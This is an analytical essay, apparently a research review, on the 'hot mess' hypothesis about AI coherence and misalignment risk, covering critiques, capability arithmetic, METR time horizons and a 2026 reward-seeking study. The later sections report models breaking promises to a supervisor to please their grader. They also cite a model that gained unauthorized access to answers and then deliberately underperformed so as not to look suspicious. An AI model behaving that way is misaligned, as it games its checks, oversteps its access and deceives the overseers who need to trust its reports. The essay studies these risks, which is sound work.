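The survey and the toy problem show trends in the same direction, but two unrelated trends would match half the time. Comparing judged coherence with error-incoherence for the same entities would give better evidence of a connection. No entity has both measures, and every model in the experiments is newer than those in the survey.

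## If smarter means less coherent, are misaligned AIs less dangerous?

If the survey is right that greater intelligence brings less coherence, the usual argument about AI risk loses one of its steps, because a superintelligent machine would not consistently pursue a single goal. The survey has no data on whether such a machine would also be less dangerous, because nobody asked the raters how much harm an entity could do.

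### What Sohl-Dickstein concluded

Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry less about an existential disaster caused by errors in an AI's values, but not that AI is safe. He thinks incoherence, which can cause industrial accidents and misinformation, is the more likely type of misalignment in practice. He also asks readers not to take his post as an argument against alignment work, which he expects to make AI more reliable soon.

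He lists several other existential risks from AI that he considers at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. Countries at war might use AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at each other's civilians. A government might ask an obedient superintelligence to make everyone compliant forever. Companies run by AI might outcompete people at every kind of work until people's savings run out. None of these requires a machine with the wrong goal. But the hot mess hypothesis should also make permanent compliance less likely, because a machine would have to hold on to one goal to enforce it.

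He adds that incoherence is less likely to surprise people. A subtly misaligned, supercoherent AI might cooperate until its goal and human interests diverged, whereas an incoherent one would show its faults at every stage of development. This is true of common faults, but testing can miss rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, yet it will appear about 100 times a day in a product that handles ten million tasks daily. One reader pointed out that a clever, coherent system could also pretend to be incoherent.

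### The argument as an amoeba might make it

Gwern thought it pointless to argue about rater error, because the conclusion wouldn't follow even from perfect data. Gwern reconstructed the reasoning like this:

1. A more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently.
2. More powerful agents are less coherent.
3. So more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones.
4. Humans are weaker than a superintelligent AI, so it can't harm them.

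Gwern objected by rewriting the opening of the post from the viewpoint of an amoeba. In this version, some amoebas fear that a human told to maximize food production will exterminate them with bleach and soap and cover the Earth in crops. The amoeba author replies that cleverer creatures are less coherent, so creating humanity is unlikely to lead to a superhuman pursuit of hygiene. But people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, usually without knowing it. Gwern had also broken thermostats by accident, despite their perfectly consistent behaviour. The US Congress, which the raters put near the bottom for coherence, still passes laws that everyone else has to obey.

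The reconstruction is unfair to the post, because Sohl-Dickstein never says that only coherent agents do harm. He predicts harm that resembles industrial accidents, and a muddled human spilling bleach on amoebas is an example of that. He needs the narrower premise that only a supercoherent agent could threaten a whole species, and amoebas are a poor counterexample to that because they are thriving.

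The passenger pigeon is a better example. Billions lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Hunters sold the birds for meat, and settlers cleared the forests where they nested. Nobody had to pursue the pigeons' extinction as a goal, let alone with superhuman consistency. So the narrower premise is false as well, at least when one side is far more powerful than the other.

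Gwern allows that a weaker claim might hold, that at a given level of power, a less coherent agent may be less likely to do harm. But anyone who makes this claim has to say how much less likely, and how fast incoherence must grow to offset the growth in power. Gwern also suspects that incoherence is being counted twice. If we judge a company's power by what it has built, we have already left out the projects it started and dropped, so we shouldn't deduct them again for incoherence. This is a good reply to anyone who starts from measured power, but a weaker one to Sohl-Dickstein, because the argument Sohl-Dickstein criticizes starts from the machine's intelligence and infers that it will be effective.

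Other readers objected that human levels of coherence would be enough to make an AI dangerous. If Congress, or a person picked at random, suddenly had the power to achieve almost anything, either would probably still gather resources and fend off rivals. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a commenter imagines a young civilization of orcas. For them, a nematode worm would be a safer neighbour than humans, and humans would be safer than the first machine substantially smarter than people, even if the worm is the most coherent of the three. The commenter thinks inferring safety from incoherence is a serious mistake, but an understandable one because writers on AI risk have themselves put so much weight on coherence.

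### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that an entity may become less coherent and still get better at achieving its aims. He describes its effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An early commenter on the post proposed the same product, calling it the "general competence factor", and argued that the classic arguments about AI risk still hold if this term replaces "intelligence" in them.

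Invented numbers show how the two factors can move in opposite directions:

| | Capability | Coherent share | Effective capability | Stray capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Later system | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The later system is much less coherent and more than five times as effective. To find the break-even point, let *C* be the earlier capability and *s* the earlier coherent share. If capability grows *k*-fold and the share changes to *s′*, effectiveness falls only if

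*k* × *C* × *s′* < *C* × *s*, which means *s′* < *s* ÷ *k*.

If capability grows tenfold, the coherent share has to fall from 0.9 to below 0.09 before the system becomes less effective, so a fall to 0.5 is far too small. If every further tenfold increase cut the share by the same proportion, the share would fall from 0.5 to 0.28 and then to 0.15, while effective capability would rise from 50 to 278 and then to about 1,540. The hot mess hypothesis could therefore be true at every level of intelligence while AI systems became steadily better at achieving their goals.

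The survey can't show which side of the break-even point real entities are on, because ranks don't record how much more capable one entity is than another.

The formula may overrate incoherent systems, because it treats stray effort as wasted when some of it does damage. The survey asked about "self-undermining behavior", which is worse than waste. If each unit of stray effort cancelled one unit of coherent effort, effective capability would be *C* × (2*s* − 1), and the earlier system would score 8 and the later one 0. Incoherence could then cancel any amount of capability, but only while the share stayed close to a half. The later system would score 8 at a share of 0.54 and 20 at 0.6. A system that undid all its own work would also be worthless to customers, so its developers probably wouldn't release it.

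Sohl-Dickstein's inference is strongest for long plans, and seizing power would presumably take many steps. If an AI has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step, and a single slip ruins the plan, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. As Hägele and colleagues point out, actions in the real world are often irreversible, so a slip may be impossible to undo. But if the AI notices and repairs nine slips in ten, its chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 37%.

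### The stray half

The last column of the table shows capability that serves no consistent purpose, which rises from 1 unit in the earlier system to 50 in the later one. If that capability causes accidents, the later system can cause much bigger ones.

Gwern compares this to a mistake about insurance. Suppose the yearly cost of each policy varies independently, with a standard deviation of €1,000. For a company with 100 policies, the standard deviation of total costs is €10,000, or €100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, it is €100,000, or €10 per policy. The larger company's costs are more predictable in percentage terms, but its bad years are worse in euros. More powerful agents might likewise do more damage on their worst days, even if they are steadier in relative terms.

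How people use AI also affects the number of accidents. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable AIs are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, and they are better at acquiring power. Both require some coherence. The third reason, which requires hardly any, is that people will use capable AIs more, give them wider powers and supervise them less. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, but people give it twenty times as many tasks, and each mistake does five times as much damage because the tasks matter more. Total damage is then ten times as high (0.1 × 20 × 5).

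The blog post that accompanied the 2026 paper gives an example of such an accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. A society can usually absorb an industrial accident, but whether it can depends on how much control people have given the AI, which the hot mess hypothesis doesn't limit. Sohl-Dickstein seems to accept this, since he later described losing control of a whole collection of hot messes as a worryingly plausible scenario.

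### Would the trend continue past human intelligence?

The survey included nothing far more intelligent than all of humanity's institutions, so applying its trend to superintelligence requires extrapolating well beyond the data.

Sohl-Dickstein concedes that the trend might break down if sufficiently intelligent entities examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent. He wonders whether people already do this when they found organizations with a mission. Gwern argues that if a supercoherent copy of an agent would be more powerful, the agent has a strong incentive to build one and let it take over. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made similar arguments about self-repair.

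One reader of the post expected coherence to become a useful aim only well above average human intelligence, and was unhappy to conclude that no experiment available in 2023 could test this. The reader was right to be unhappy, because if evidence about ants and people can't count against a claim about superintelligence, it can't support the claim either, and supporters have to rely on theory.

People are the one example of a species clever enough to notice its own inconsistency, and they mostly live with it. A commenter in the 2026 discussion expects to take up entirely new projects that needn't fit the old ones, and hasn't seen a good argument that smarter minds must end up serving one grand purpose. This supports Sohl-Dickstein against the idea of an AI with a single eternal goal. But an agent doesn't need a grand purpose to be dangerous. A general whose personal life is in chaos can still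 carry out a coup if he concentrates on it for six weeks. Most dangerous plans require coherence only within one project, which the survey didn't measure separately because raters gave each entity a single rank for everything it does.

AI systems also differ from ants in that developers choose what to select for. Customers pay for models that finish long jobs, and RobertM points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are working hard to build them. Another critic wondered how anyone could propose the hypothesis in an industry so eager for models that stay coherent for longer. That critic later granted that developers could make a vastly capable model that does badly on long tasks because it was never taught to break new problems into familiar ones, but companies don't want that kind of model.

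Hägele and colleagues write that we shouldn't expect AIs to act as optimizers "without considerable effort". This is compatible with the critics' position, because the companies are making that effort. In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

### Long tasks in late 2026

Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to settle the question about the product by measuring effective capability directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now does something close to this. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, double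 roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A model can't do 27 hours' worth of a programmer's work if it loses track of its goal. So if the coherent share of models' capability has fallen since 2025, total capability has grown more than enough to make up for it, at least on tasks like these. People assigned these tasks rather than the models choosing them, but the ability to keep to a long assignment would serve a bad aim equally well.

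METR (2026) warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unsupervised, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

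Ordinary work is messier than METR's checkable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates from METR's data of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At the current rate, going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take just over six doublings, or a little under two years. But these results are a reason not to assume that the trend will carry over to work that needs judgement.

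A horizon also doesn't show how models fail. A model that completes every 27-hour task on half of its attempts is erratic, while one that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest is perfectly steady, yet both have the same horizon. Longer horizons are therefore compatible with errors that are mostly variance, as the hot mess hypothesis predicts.

### Models that side with their grader

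*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about steady misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

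Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

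| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late version. In 14 other coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the late versions hadn't simply become more suggestible.

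An observer who watched both copies of the late version without knowing about the documents would see broken promises in 48% of cases and might call the model a hot mess. But each copy's beliefs about its grader explain most of the disorder. This is the crow problem from the survey, but more worrying because the hidden rule conflicts with what the developers want.

The result also weakens the claim that the more likely kind of misalignment will be obvious early. A model that aims to please its grader looks obedient whenever the grader rewards obedience. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

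Still, pleasing a grader is very different from maximizing paperclips. The o3 versions were unfinished, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested, since a model may seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. It is also unclear what such a model would do without a grader to please. It might behave erratically, as Sohl-Dickstein would expect.

### When the training goal itself is wrong

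Hägele and colleagues anticipated such an exception. They split a model's bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between its behaviour and the training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Greater capability can shrink the first gap and the variance, but it can't shrink the second gap, because a more capable model learns the training objective more accurately, including its flaws.

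For example, suppose the flaw in the objective contributes 0.3 to the bias. A weak model adds another 0.4 and has a variance of 0.5. Its squared bias is 0.7², or 0.49, so variance makes up about half of its error. A much stronger model adds only 0.04 and has a variance of 0.005. Its squared bias is 0.34², or about 0.116, so variance makes up only 4% of its error. The stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, and nearly all of them are in the same direction.

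Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, but they worry that this part of the bias would come to dominate when the objective is badly specified. The argument about AI risk concerns such cases, since it starts from a goal that differs slightly from human values. The 2026 experiments are therefore weak evidence about the situation people fear most, and the o3 results suggest that errors in that situation become more consistent with training. Hägele and colleagues recommend more research into badly specified goals and into models that exploit flaws in their rewards, which seems right either way.

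### A warning sign

Sohl-Dickstein proposed testing his view by watching whether intelligence and coherence start to increase together. If they do, he wrote, we should worry that AI systems might show the scarier type of misalignment. By some measures this has already happened. Larger models mostly have more consistent preferences, and newer ones complete longer tasks. The results on error-incoherence are mixed.

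As he stated it, the sign would give many false alarms, because a model that does its assigned work more dependably, as developers want, also counts as more coherent. It could also miss real danger. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose what users preferred because they expected graders to reward that choice. A more specific sign would be misbehaviour that becomes easier to predict from a single aim as training continues, as it did between the early and late versions of o3.
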